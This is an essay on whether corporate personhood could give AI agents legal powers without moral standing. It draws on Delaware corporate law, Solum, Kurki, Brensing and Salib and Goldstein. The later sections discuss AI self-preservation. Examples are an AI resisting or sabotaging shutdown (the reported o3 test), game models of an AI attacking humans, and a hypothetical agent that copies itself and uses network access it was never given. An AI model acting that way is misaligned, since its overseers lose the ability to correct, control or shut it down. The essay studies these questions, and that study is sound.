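# Corporate personhood as a model for AI agents: legal powers without moral standing

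## What a corporation may do in law and how the state can end it

Corporate personhood is the legal practice of treating a company as the holder of rights and duties in its own name, separate from its owners and employees. A company can own a warehouse, borrow money against it and sue a customer who does not pay. If its shareholders sell their shares or its directors retire, the company still owns the warehouse, owes the debt and can continue the lawsuit. It has these rights and duties even though hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings.

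Corporate personhood might also work for AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, writing code or placing orders, without a person approving each step. An agent that feels nothing might still be able to hold property, make binding contracts and appear in court, as a company does. If so, legislators could decide on its legal powers without first determining whether it has experiences, which nobody yet knows how to do. Bills in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 on AI-run companies have made this a practical matter. Whether the model fits depends largely on what legal personhood gives a company and how secure that status is.

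### Persons, agents and patients

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths* that most legal systems recognise two forms: natural persons, who are human beings, and juristic persons, which exist only because the law creates them. Companies are the usual example of a juristic person, but temples in India and a river in New Zealand also qualify.

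Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a birth certificate records a person who already exists, and that withdrawing it does not end that person's existence. Registering a company, however, brings the company into being. States have mostly done this for practical reasons. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, traces the idea to the Roman *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which let towns and religious bodies act in law as single subjects. He argues that later lawmakers extended it to guilds, trusts and corporations because it helped them manage assets and keep obligations alive, not because they saw moral worth in the recipients. Chesterman distinguishes between asking "who can act" and asking "who ought to matter".

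Philosophers distinguish between agents, moral agents and moral patients. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them, whether or not it feels anything. A moral agent can rightly be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient can be wronged for its own sake. A healthy adult is all three. A newborn baby is a moral patient, since carelessly dropping it wrongs the baby and not just its parents, but nobody blames it for crying. A chess program may be an agent in a minimal sense, but few people think that it deserves blame or that deleting it wrongs it.

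Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient. The most common answer is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient being has welfare interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the being itself. The usual view is that a corporation is an agent of some kind but has no welfare interests, though some philosophers doubt one or the other of these claims.

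The law can therefore grant powers to act separately from protections. Agency-only standing means legal powers to act, granted without any claim that the holder is a moral patient. A protection is a legal safeguard against being harmed, owned or destroyed, granted for the holder's own sake. For example, cruelty laws protect dogs without giving them the power to sign a lease. A company has that power but is not covered by cruelty laws.

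### What a legal right is made of

The word "right" is too broad for what follows. Lawyers and philosophers commonly divide it into four terms, using a scheme from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes familiar rights, such as private property, as combinations of these terms.

A *claim* is a right that someone else do or not do something. If Tom borrows $50 from Ruth, she has a claim that he repay her, and he has the matching duty.

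A *privilege* is the absence of a duty. Ruth may ride her own bicycle because she owes nobody a duty to leave it in the shed. A privilege alone does not oblige anyone to help her or get out of her way; she also needs claims for that.

A *power* is the ability to change a legal position by one's own act. Ruth uses a power when she sells Tom a bicycle, because the sale transfers ownership from her to him.

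A person has an *immunity* when someone else lacks such a power over them. Ruth has an immunity against Tom because he cannot make himself the owner in her place by signing a paper that says so.

In these terms, a revocable liberty is a bundle of privileges and powers whose holder has no immunity against their withdrawal by the state. A driving licence, for example, permits its holder to drive, but the state may later take that permission away. The licensing authority can withdraw the licence only on certain grounds and after certain steps, and a police officer has no power to withdraw it on a whim. How hard a revocable liberty is to revoke depends on who holds the power of withdrawal and what they must show.

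### Property, contracts and lawsuits

Delaware is the natural place to look because its companies include 67.7% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The figure comes from *Facts and Myths*, a page on the state's corporate law site.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, anyone may form a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate gives the corporation's name, its registered office and agent, the shares it may issue, the person forming it and its purpose, which can be simply "any lawful act or activity." It is the modern charter, the state's grant that creates the corporation. The corporation lasts indefinitely unless the certificate sets an end date. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces in *Commencement of corporate existence*, the corporation exists from the date of filing, "subject to dissolution or other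 termination of its existence," so the possibility of termination is part of the grant from the start.

Every corporation gets a standard set of powers, whether or not its certificate mentions them. The Delaware Code lists eighteen, and the most relevant here concern property, contracts and litigation. A corporation may acquire land and goods by purchase, gift or will, and may hold, mortgage and sell them. It may make contracts, borrow and guarantee certain debts. It may sue and be sued in its own name in any court.

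In Hohfeld's terms, this list mixes several kinds of legal relation. Owning a van gives the company a claim against thieves, a privilege of using the van and a power to sell it. When the company makes a contract, it exercises a power that creates claims and duties on both sides. "Be sued" is an odd item in a list of powers, because it describes exposure to a power that other people hold. It is still useful to the company, because few people would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. For a similar reason, a contract is not void merely because the company had no authority to make it. A stockholder or the state's attorney general may object in court, but once the deal has gone through, the other party cannot lose it on that ground alone.

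A company's property is separate from its owners' property. A shareholder with a tenth of the stock does not own a tenth of the company's warehouse and may not take a forklift from it for herself. Her personal creditors can go after her shares, but they have no direct claim on the forklift. The company's creditors normally have no claim on her house, because of limited liability, the rule that owners do not normally have to pay a company's debts themselves. This is the default in Delaware, where stockholders are liable only for their own conduct unless the certificate of incorporation makes them personally liable for the company's debts.

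Limited liability lets people invest in a business that they do not run and cannot watch closely. It also shifts some of the risk to anyone the business leaves unpaid. Courts can set the rule aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", when people use a company for fraud or injustice, but Chesterman writes that corporate law still struggles with the moral hazard. US courts have also given corporations some constitutional rights, which are harder for a legislature to take back than powers granted by statute.

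### Three theories of the corporation

According to the fiction theory, the holder of these powers does not, strictly speaking, exist. The corporation is a way of speaking that lets lawyers deal with many people at once, and its gains and losses really belong to those people. Chesterman quotes the US Supreme Court's 1819 description of a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", which supporters of both the fiction theory and the concession theory have used.

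The concession theory is more about where a corporation's legal status comes from than what a corporation is. It holds that the state grants this status. People may pool their money and work together as they please, but they cannot create a new legal person just by agreeing to. Since the state grants the status, it can attach conditions and take the status back if the holder breaks them.

Realists hold that a corporation acts through human agents but over time develops interests and an identity that are not simply those of any of them. The philosopher Peter French defended an extreme version of this view in 1979, arguing that corporations are moral persons as well as legal ones. A realist can think that a corporation *deserves* recognition, which makes no sense on the fiction theory. Even so, as Chesterman observes, the state still decides whether to grant it.

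Judges have rarely needed to choose between theories of legal personality. John Dewey remarked a century ago, in a passage that Chesterman quotes, that courts and legislators work "sometimes without any conception or theory at all" of it. This offers some reassurance to anyone who wants to extend the status to something new, since lawmakers have extended it before without agreeing on what it was. But the theories do matter when a state tries to dissolve a company, because someone then has to identify who would lose something and what they would lose.

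### How a corporation ends

Dissolution legally ends a company, after which its debts are paid and what remains is distributed. The owners usually choose to dissolve it themselves. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the board passes a resolution, the stockholders receive notice of a meeting, and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve. If every voting stockholder consents in writing, they can dissolve the company without the board. Neither route requires a reason. The company files a certificate of dissolution and must pay its franchise tax, an annual charge for being a Delaware corporation.

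A dissolved corporation remains a legal person for three years, or longer if a court orders it, but only for limited purposes. It can sue and be sued, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what is left, but it cannot carry on its old business. It must pay creditors before stockholders and set money aside for claims that are likely to surface later. If the money will not cover every debt, the company pays in order of priority, and creditors of equal rank receive the same fraction of what they are owed. The Delaware Code lets stockholders revoke the dissolution by another vote within those three years.

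The Delaware Code also voids a corporation's charter if the corporation goes a year without paying its franchise tax or filing a complete annual report. The secretary of state, who keeps the company register, must warn the company by 30 November that its charter will lapse unless it pays and files by 1 March, and may allow extra time for good cause. Later in the year the governor issues a proclamation repealing the charters on a list of defaulters. Anyone who goes on using the powers of a listed company risks a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. The governor can restore a charter that was listed by mistake. A company that did default can revive its charter by filing a certificate and paying the arrears, and the revival validates the contracts that its people made in the meantime.

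The more severe way for the state to end a corporation is through section 284 of the corporation law. Under it, the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that handles most corporate disputes, may revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The attorney general must file a complaint and argue the case, and nonuse is not a ground during the corporation's first two years. After revoking a charter, the court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the business, taking account of the rights of stockholders and creditors. The corporation cannot use the easy revival available to tax defaulters.

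Judges have not treated the broad word "abuse" as giving the state unlimited power to end a corporation. The classic treatment is Judge Finch's opinion in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided on 24 June 1890. The company had joined a combination of sugar refiners in 1887, and a board of eleven men acquired all of its stock in exchange for certificates. The board chose the company's directors, took its earnings and could mortgage its refinery. On the board's orders, the company stopped refining sugar, which reduced the supply on the market. The state sued to forfeit the company's charter.

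Finch called the remedy "corporate death" and required the state to prove both that the company had broken the terms of its existence and that the breach harmed or threatened the public. A merely formal breach was not enough, and private disputes belonged in private lawsuits. He wrote that a corporation's life is "less than that of the humblest citizen", but that the state may not destroy it "without clear and abundant reason". He thought this would hold even for a legislature debating repeal. His concern was for other people rather than the company, because a great deal of their property and business is tied up in a corporation and they suffer if it ends without cause.

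The company's lawyers argued that only the stockholders had acted and that the corporation, a separate entity, was innocent. Finch answered with the fiction theory, which treats the entity as a figure of speech for what many people do together. He reasoned that the state had given the charter to those people for their own use. "The benefit is theirs, the punishment is theirs," he wrote. All the judges agreed that the company should be dissolved, but they did not take up the larger argument about monopoly.

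A corporation's owners can dissolve it at will, but the state normally cannot. This matters to the debate about AI because Alexander and Simon write that states may dissolve corporations at their discretion, and conclude that an AI in corporate form already has an off-switch. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that corporations "can be dissolved at will (with an appropriate process)", but that process restricts the state more than "at will" suggests. Tax officials need a year's default and must give warning. An attorney general needs grounds, evidence and a judge who agrees. Even proof of serious wrongdoing may not be enough. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter in an open legal casebook, describes revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. H2O also reports that a New York court in February 2024 found fraud in Donald Trump's businesses but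 declined to dissolve them because it saw little risk of further fraud.

The legislature has the most discretion. Under the Delaware provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*, it may amend or repeal the whole corporation law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly", but it may not cancel remedies for liabilities that a company has already incurred. This power is poorly suited to dealing with a single troublesome company, because repealing the law would affect every other Delaware corporation.

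A Delaware corporation has no general immunity against the legislature. It has a conditional immunity against the attorney general, who cannot end it until a court finds the grounds proved. Its powers are still revocable liberties, but a company that pays its tax, files its reports and obeys the law ordinarily gives officials no grounds to revoke them. An AI agent with the same standing would be in the same position. Alexander and Simon's underlying contrast is better supported, since the state can end a corporation's legal existence entirely but cannot do that to a natural person.

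### One small company from filing to dissolution

Suppose Ruth and Tom start a delivery company in Delaware. Each pays in $20,000 and takes half the shares. They have given up the use of $40,000 and in return have capped what they can lose. Nobody else is worse off yet, but anyone who later has a claim against the business will have to collect from the company's money, not theirs.

The company buys a van for $30,000. The company owns the van, and its shareholders, Ruth and Tom, have only an indirect interest in it. Tom may not sell it to pay for a holiday. If he falls behind on his credit card, the bank can pursue his shares but cannot seize the van. This protects Ruth and the company's suppliers but limits what the bank can recover.

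Pete, an employee, knocks down a cyclist, Grace, while making a delivery. She sues the company, which probably has more money than Pete, and wins $50,000. Leaving aside insurance and legal fees, Ruth and Tom lose most or all of the value of their shares, but their houses are safe because neither of them was driving or did anything else wrong. Pete remains liable for his own carelessness.

Ruth and Tom vote to dissolve the company. After selling the van, it has $36,000. It owes Grace $50,000 and a garage $10,000, and the two debts rank equally, so each creditor receives 60 cents on the dollar: $30,000 for Grace and $6,000 for the garage owner. Ruth and Tom get nothing back, and Pete loses his job. The garage owner is $4,000 short, but he chose to give credit and could have asked Ruth for a personal guarantee. Grace is $20,000 short and never had a chance to bargain. The company loses all its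 assets and ceases to exist, but on the usual view this is not bad for the company itself.

The order of payment would have mattered more to the owners if the company had ended with $100,000. It would have paid the $60,000 in full and distributed $20,000 each to Ruth and Tom. If a customer sued two years later on a valid $30,000 claim that the winding-up had missed, Delaware law would require each stockholder to return no more than her share of the claim or the amount she received, whichever is less. Ruth and Tom would each return $15,000, half of the claim, and the customer would recover everything. If the claim were for $60,000, each half would be $30,000, which is more than either owner had received. They would each return their full $20,000, and the customer would lose the remaining $20,000.

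## The case that legal powers do not require sentience

Ruth and Tom's delivery company bought a van, defended a lawsuit and paid its creditors what it could, and nobody had to ask whether it could feel anything. Several writers on law and AI think that the same could go for a software agent. Their argument has five steps:

1. Corporations hold legal powers, such as the powers to own property, make contracts and sue.
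2. Corporations have no welfare interests, because nothing is good or bad for a corporation itself.
3. So a thing does not need welfare interests to hold these powers.
4. An AI agent could meet the conditions that do matter, such as keeping track of what it owes and having the means to pay.
5. So an AI agent could hold these powers, whether or not it feels anything.

If corporations hold legal powers without having welfare interests, then welfare interests are not necessary for holding legal powers. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, even if corporations are unusual in other ways. The argument applies whether corporations are fictions or, as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their work on group agency, agents in their own right, provided that they have no welfare.

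Someone who suspects that corporations have welfare can still accept a weaker version of the argument. Lawmakers gave companies legal powers without first finding out whether companies have welfare, so they could do the same for AI agents.

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) argues that a contract with an AI makes sense if the other party can rely on the AI to adjust its later behaviour to what it has agreed. A moral promise may require some inner experience of what one is agreeing to, but he thinks a legal contract certainly does not. Critics who believe that a company qualifies for legal powers only because it is made up of people would require the same of an AI agent, which would fail that condition.

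Even if every step is right, the argument removes only one objection to giving AI agents legal powers and leaves open whether they should have them. Suppose an official refuses Tom a driving licence because he never went to university. Pointing to licensed drivers who never went either would show that this is a bad reason, but not that Tom can drive, or that anyone would be better off if he did.

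### Solum's artificial trustee

The best-known test case is whether an AI could serve as a trustee, which the law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) examined in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. A trustee holds legal title to property and must manage it for another person's benefit. For example, Ruth might put $500,000 in trust for her nephew and instruct the trustee to invest it in listed shares and pay him the income. US trust law already accepts corporations and government bodies as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum did not think this settled whether an AI could be one, because corporations have human directors and executives.

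He imagined an AI gradually taking over a trustee's job. At first a program buys the shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions. Then programs become better investors than humans, and people setting up trusts start instructing their trustees to follow the program's advice. One human can now look after thousands of trusts, because she does little except sign documents. Eventually someone setting up a trust decides to leave the human out, perhaps to save her fee, or for fear that she will embezzle the money or lose it by overruling the program.

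A human trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, but the AI in this example owns nothing to repay it with. Solum replied that the AI could carry insurance, possibly more cheaply than a human could. If a careless investment lost Ruth's nephew $80,000, the insurer would pay him, and compensating the victim is the main purpose of negligence liability.

Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, however, and an AI cannot go to jail. Solum's answer depended on what punishment is for. If its purpose is to deter theft, there is no need to punish a program that cannot steal, and that inability would be a reason to prefer it to a human. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to educate the public, punishing a program seems to make no sense. Solum admitted that this was a difficulty but pointed out that it applies to corporations too. They face criminal charges even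 though it is far from certain that they can deserve punishment.

The weakest part of this reply is the assumption that the program cannot steal. Solum acknowledged in a footnote that someone could program an AI to steal, and that a sufficiently intelligent one might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information. This is a serious possibility for agents that choose their own means to a goal. Kurki has a better answer for these agents. An agent that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its actions will count a fine or a shutdown as a disadvantage, because either would interfere with its goals. It needs neither feelings nor concern for itself to do this. People would have to test a particular AI agent to find out whether it would respond this way.

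Solum spent longer on the worry that an AI would lack judgment. A trust's terms might require the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. A program might go on buying them because they look cheap. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs more income now and the children who will receive the capital when she dies, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum suggested writing simple trusts that avoid most such decisions, or having a human take over when one comes up. He also remarked that human trustees often handle lawsuits badly. But he found no legal category of trustee for simple trusts only, so unless the law created one, an AI would need broad competence to qualify. Even then, he would not have accepted an AI that left a trust without a capable trustee whenever someone unexpectedly sued.

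In 1992 Solum saw no immediate prospect of AI that could cope with complicated new situations. Today's AI agents can read a trust deed and work out what to do if a stock exchange closes, so the objection that AI lacks judgment is now much weaker. That objection also concerns competence, which an AI could have or lack whether or not it has feelings.

An AI could arguably still be the trustee even if a human must step in for the hard cases. Solum compared this with appointing a friend as trustee on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is a lawsuit. If nobody ever sues, it would be odd to say that the trustee was some unnamed lawyer rather than the friend.

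Solum thought that asking about an AI's inner mental life was not useful in deciding whether it could serve as a trustee, and he did not treat its lack of a soul or feelings as an objection. He took up those objections in a separate thought experiment, in which an AI goes to court to claim constitutional rights for its own sake, such as the right not to be a slave.

He was more cautious on that question. He argued that a court in a society with many religions should not rest its decision on a belief about souls. He thought the science had not settled whether feelings are computations that a machine could reproduce or depend on hormones and other features of human bodies. If people dealt every day with AIs that behaved as though they were conscious, he expected jurors to be inclined to believe them. But he added that a good scientific theory of consciousness might show the behaviour to be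 an imitation, which would probably be decisive. He also accepted that the answer mattered, because he saw no reason to give an AI such rights for its own sake if it could not experience its own life as good or bad.

An entity needs competence and some way of paying for mistakes to manage a trust, whereas its claim to protection for its own sake depends on whether its life can go well or badly for it. This difference supports giving AI agents legal powers without moral standing.

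Solum warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with corporations when discussing constitutional rights for AI. He wrote that corporations' constitutional rights may only stand in for the rights of shareholders, who lose out if the state takes the company's property. But when discussing trustees, he compared an AI's owner to a company's stockholders and suggested that the two cases might differ less than they first appear to. The 2026 essay *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against legal personhood for AI, overstates his warning by presenting him as ultimately rejecting the comparison.

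### Chopra and White on software as an agent

Samir Chopra and Laurence White went further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she assumes that it is trying to win and will not overlook an obvious threat. Chopra and White proposed treating a program as an intentional agent whenever that is the best way to interpret and predict what it does.

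Whether the law treats a purchasing program as a tool or as its owner's representative could change who bears a loss. An owner must normally honour whatever a tool buys, but a purchase outside a representative's authority may not bind her. Kurki reports an example from Chopra and White in which a program wrongly infers, from deals its owner was happy with, that she would accept another. That owner would prefer the law to treat the program as her representative, though the seller might not.

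Chopra and White noted that the law already recognises children, ships and companies as persons. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes their conclusion that "there is nothing to prevent" the law from recognising artificial agents too. They also wrote that denying personhood to autonomous AI agents would be "chauvinistic" at best. The argument from corporations supports their claim about what the law could do, but not the charge of chauvinism. Refusing a company permission to open a bank may be bad policy, but it does not wrong the company for its own sake. Likewise, denying personhood to an AI agent without welfare interests would not wrong the agent for its own sake.

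*Tool or Colleague?* also objects that the intentional stance begins as a useful pretence and ends as a claim that the software really has intentions, which people must then respect. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from a program's predictable behaviour that it deserves respect. But a supplier who sells to an AI purchasing agent only needs to know that it will pay on delivery, and that he can collect from somebody if it does not. Courts would sometimes have to decide what such an agent knew, and Delaware's 2026 draft bill has rules for presuming an AI's knowledge.

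### Protection and power as separate parts of personhood

In Kurki's bundle theory, legal personhood is a collection of separate legal positions, or "incidents", and something can have several of them without the rest. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) divides natural persons into passive and active legal persons. Infants are passive legal persons because they have rights but need others to administer them, and the law does not hold them responsible for what they do. Adults of sound mind are active legal persons as well, because they can run their own affairs and are legally responsible for their actions.

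A baby who inherits a house owns it, but she cannot sign a contract to sell it, so her guardian has to arrange any sale. She also won't be prosecuted for smashing a neighbour's vase. Yet the law protects her life as fully as any adult's. A company, by contrast, can sell a house and pay damages, but its owners can lawfully vote to dissolve it.

Kurki writes that an AI that mattered for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person, as an infant is. An AI that did not could be a legal person only by bearing legal duties or exercising powers such as making contracts, as a company does. He also imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. If the robots did matter for their own sake, the act would give them rights. Kurki doubts that it would make them legal persons, since animals have similar protections and the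 law still classes them as property. A legislature could therefore give an AI either protection or legal powers without giving it both.

Legal powers come in degrees. Kurki asks how separate an AI's assets and debts are from its owner's, and how far anyone can overrule its decisions. When a bank's trading software buys shares, the bank is the buyer, so the software has neither separate assets nor any independence. If the bank instead sets up a subsidiary for the AI to run, with a board that can cancel large trades, the money is partly separate but the AI is still supervised. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and could take back at will. He concludes that such a subsidiary would extend the bank's legal personhood rather than make the AI a legal person.

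### Brensing's two-tier company

Karsten Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a very similar arrangement called limited legal personhood. An AI would handle the daily business of an operating company, which could hold assets, make contracts and sell services. A holding company would own the operating company and act as its director, with the power to veto its decisions and shut it down. A natural person would control the holding company.

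The operating company's articles would restrict its activities, barring work on weapons, for example. Half of its net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. A breach of criminal law would suspend the AI's autonomy immediately, and the holding company would take over. Less clear-cut problems, such as a persistent shortage of revenue, would lead to a review first. Brensing reports that a pilot using a company in Cyprus is under development.

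Brensing considers the objection that an entity must be conscious to have moral or legal status, and that nobody can currently show that an AI is conscious. He replies that this confuses what people owe an entity with whether it can hold rights, bear duties and make contracts. Corporations, trusts and states can do these things without being conscious. He also considers the objection that an AI only simulates thinking, and answers that governance should depend on what the system does. He would look at whether it sets its own intermediate goals, plans over long periods and causes harm that cannot easily be traced to any one person's decision.

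His reply is sound about legal powers, but his design does not test it, because the operating company holds the powers and the AI has none. On Kurki's analysis, the AI would be closer to a Roman slave managing a *peculium* than to a new legal person. His proposal has the advantage of needing much less new law than a separate legal status for AI would.

Brensing also argues for acting now as a precaution, because treating a conscious being as an object would be worse than recognising something that turned out to have no moral status. This reason fits his design poorly, because a human could still shut the AI down and nothing would protect it for its own sake. Accountability is a better reason, since anyone the AI harmed would know which company to sue. Collecting damages could be harder. Brensing says the holding company would bear ultimate liability, but limited liability would normally shield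 it as the owner. The victim would need either a guarantee from the holding company or a court willing to pierce the corporate veil, which Brensing expects courts to do where people have used the structure to evade their obligations.

### Whose interests the rights would serve

A more basic objection is that only something with interests can have rights. This objection rests on the interest theory of rights, under which, as Kurki explains, a person has a claim when someone else's duty serves that person's interests. Ruth has a claim to repayment because getting her money back is good for her. If nothing is good for an AI agent, no duty can serve its interests, and it has no claims. As Kurki notes in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, many prominent legal positivists, who hold that what the law is does not depend on its moral merit, accept limits on who or what can hold rights. It is therefore not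 enough to reply that a legislature can give rights to anything it likes.

The objection applies to legal claims, not powers. But an AI agent could do little with powers if it had no claims. If it sold a market report for $500 and had no claim to the money, the customer would owe it nothing.

The rival "will theory" avoids the problem. It defines the holder of a right as whoever can enforce or waive the other party's duty, and an AI agent could do both. But babies can do neither, so on this theory they have no rights, as Kurki points out in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. This is a serious drawback of using the theory to justify giving claims to software.

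A better reply is that an entity's rights can serve the interests of others, as the delivery company's claim to its van served Ruth, Tom and the creditors. Solum reasoned similarly about AI, suggesting that the law might give an AI freedom of speech because people would benefit from the information it produced.

Kurki considers how this might work when there are no shareholders to benefit. He describes a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript, though none of its board members cares what happens to it. As administrators, they still have an interest in doing their work without interference, and this interest passes to whoever replaces them. An AI that took over from the board could have the same interest without any personal stake. If the foundation brought in a newer AI after five years, the old one would lose its claims.

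In Kurki's business example, an unpopular property tycoon wants to raise land values in a district where nobody will deal with him. He founds a company to promote business there, puts an AI in charge and gives up his ownership. Kurki borrows this legal route from Shawn Bayern and does not vouch for it. If a customer owes the company $5,000, only the company has a claim to the money. The claim serves the purpose the tycoon chose, but it helps him no more than it helps anyone else who owns land there.

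Supporters of legal powers for an AI agent need to say whose interests its rights would serve. In Solum's example, the rights would serve the trust's beneficiary. In Brensing's, they would serve the person behind the holding company and the causes that receive half the profits. It is much harder to name anyone when an AI agent is no longer under human control and pursues goals that no person chose.

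Kurki considers an AI that runs a company with no owners and, perhaps because of a programming error, begins to use the company against the interests of its creator and everyone else. He would still call the AI a legal person as long as courts enforced its contracts, because its customers' debts must be owed to someone. But he thinks the law would probably be morally wrong to let it keep that status. The comparison with companies supports him, because if the AI has no welfare interests, the state would not wrong it by taking its powers away. The state would still have to provide for the AI's creditors, as in any dissolution.

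## The case for giving AI agents corporate rights to make cooperation possible

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that lawmakers should give some rights to AIs whose goals conflict with human ones. They would let advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Their aim is to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs feel anything.

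### Why an AI without rights would attack

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company may retrain it, replace it or switch it off, and courts and police would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner has a reason to shut it down and use the computers for a system with an 80% overlap. The AI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is off.

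They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

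If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters because each side does worse in war than in peace and gets the most by attacking an opponent who does not fight back.

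Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. A law against deleting AIs looks more promising. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which owners may not delete an AI but may still make it work almost entirely for them. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. This keeps the peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

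But this solution fails if the numbers change slightly. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to keep the peace and humans would need more than 3,000, so no split would satisfy both. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything the AI gains is something humans could otherwise take.

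### How small trades change the result

Humans and AIs cannot rely on a peace treaty, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an agreement in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

Without enforcement, small trades have the same problem as the larger conflict. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If one side cheats by taking what it was promised and giving nothing back, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both therefore cheat, or do not trade. If courts enforce contracts, a side that cheats while the other performs must pay damages and legal costs, which leaves each side with 2. Performing is then better whatever the other side does, because it brings 3 instead of 2 if the other performs, and 2 instead of 1 if the other does not.

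A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, and the larger game looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The AI now does best by trading if humans trade, but it still does better by attacking if it expects them to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace and war are both stable outcomes, so a lot depends on what each side expects. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a chance of up to 83%. The importance of expectations is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early. By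 sharing gains with AIs they could still dominate, people would give up more than they had to, which would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

Their model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading ends for good. On average there will be 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking yields more, however many trades the game allows. For trading to yield more with these payoffs, the chance has to be below 0.06%. So the two sides need good reason to expect that trade will last, as well as courts that enforce each contract.

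Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they come from humans, who could not copy themselves or quickly become far more capable than their neighbours. Even among humans, trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

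### What has to be true of the AI

The AI must have goals and adjust its behaviour to what helps or hinders them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes an agent as a system that adapts robustly across many settings to achieve coherent goals. Ward found mixed evidence on whether the language models of the time were agents in this sense.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites later and stronger evidence, including agents that plan live events and complete programming tasks that take experts nearly five hours. It also cites a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told in the prompt that they would never run again. This suggests that what happens after a shutdown can affect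 how an AI behaves, but it does not show that an AI would give up a chance to seize power for the sake of years of trade.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also applies only to "moderate-power" AI systems, which humans cannot reliably control but which would take a real risk by attacking. A weaker AI cannot pose a great threat whatever rights it has, and an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would have little reason to trade instead.

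Finally, people must still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could, even if AIs become better than people at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI short of computing time might pay people to look after its servers. If the AI were short of energy instead, the trade could collapse, because people need energy to live and would compete with the AI for it.

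This economic argument shows that an AI could gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. Peace also requires that the AI gain more by trading than by taking everything people own.

### A company that humans own and AIs run

Courts cannot enforce a contract against an AI or fine it unless they can identify it. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who asks an AI to speed up a slow internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

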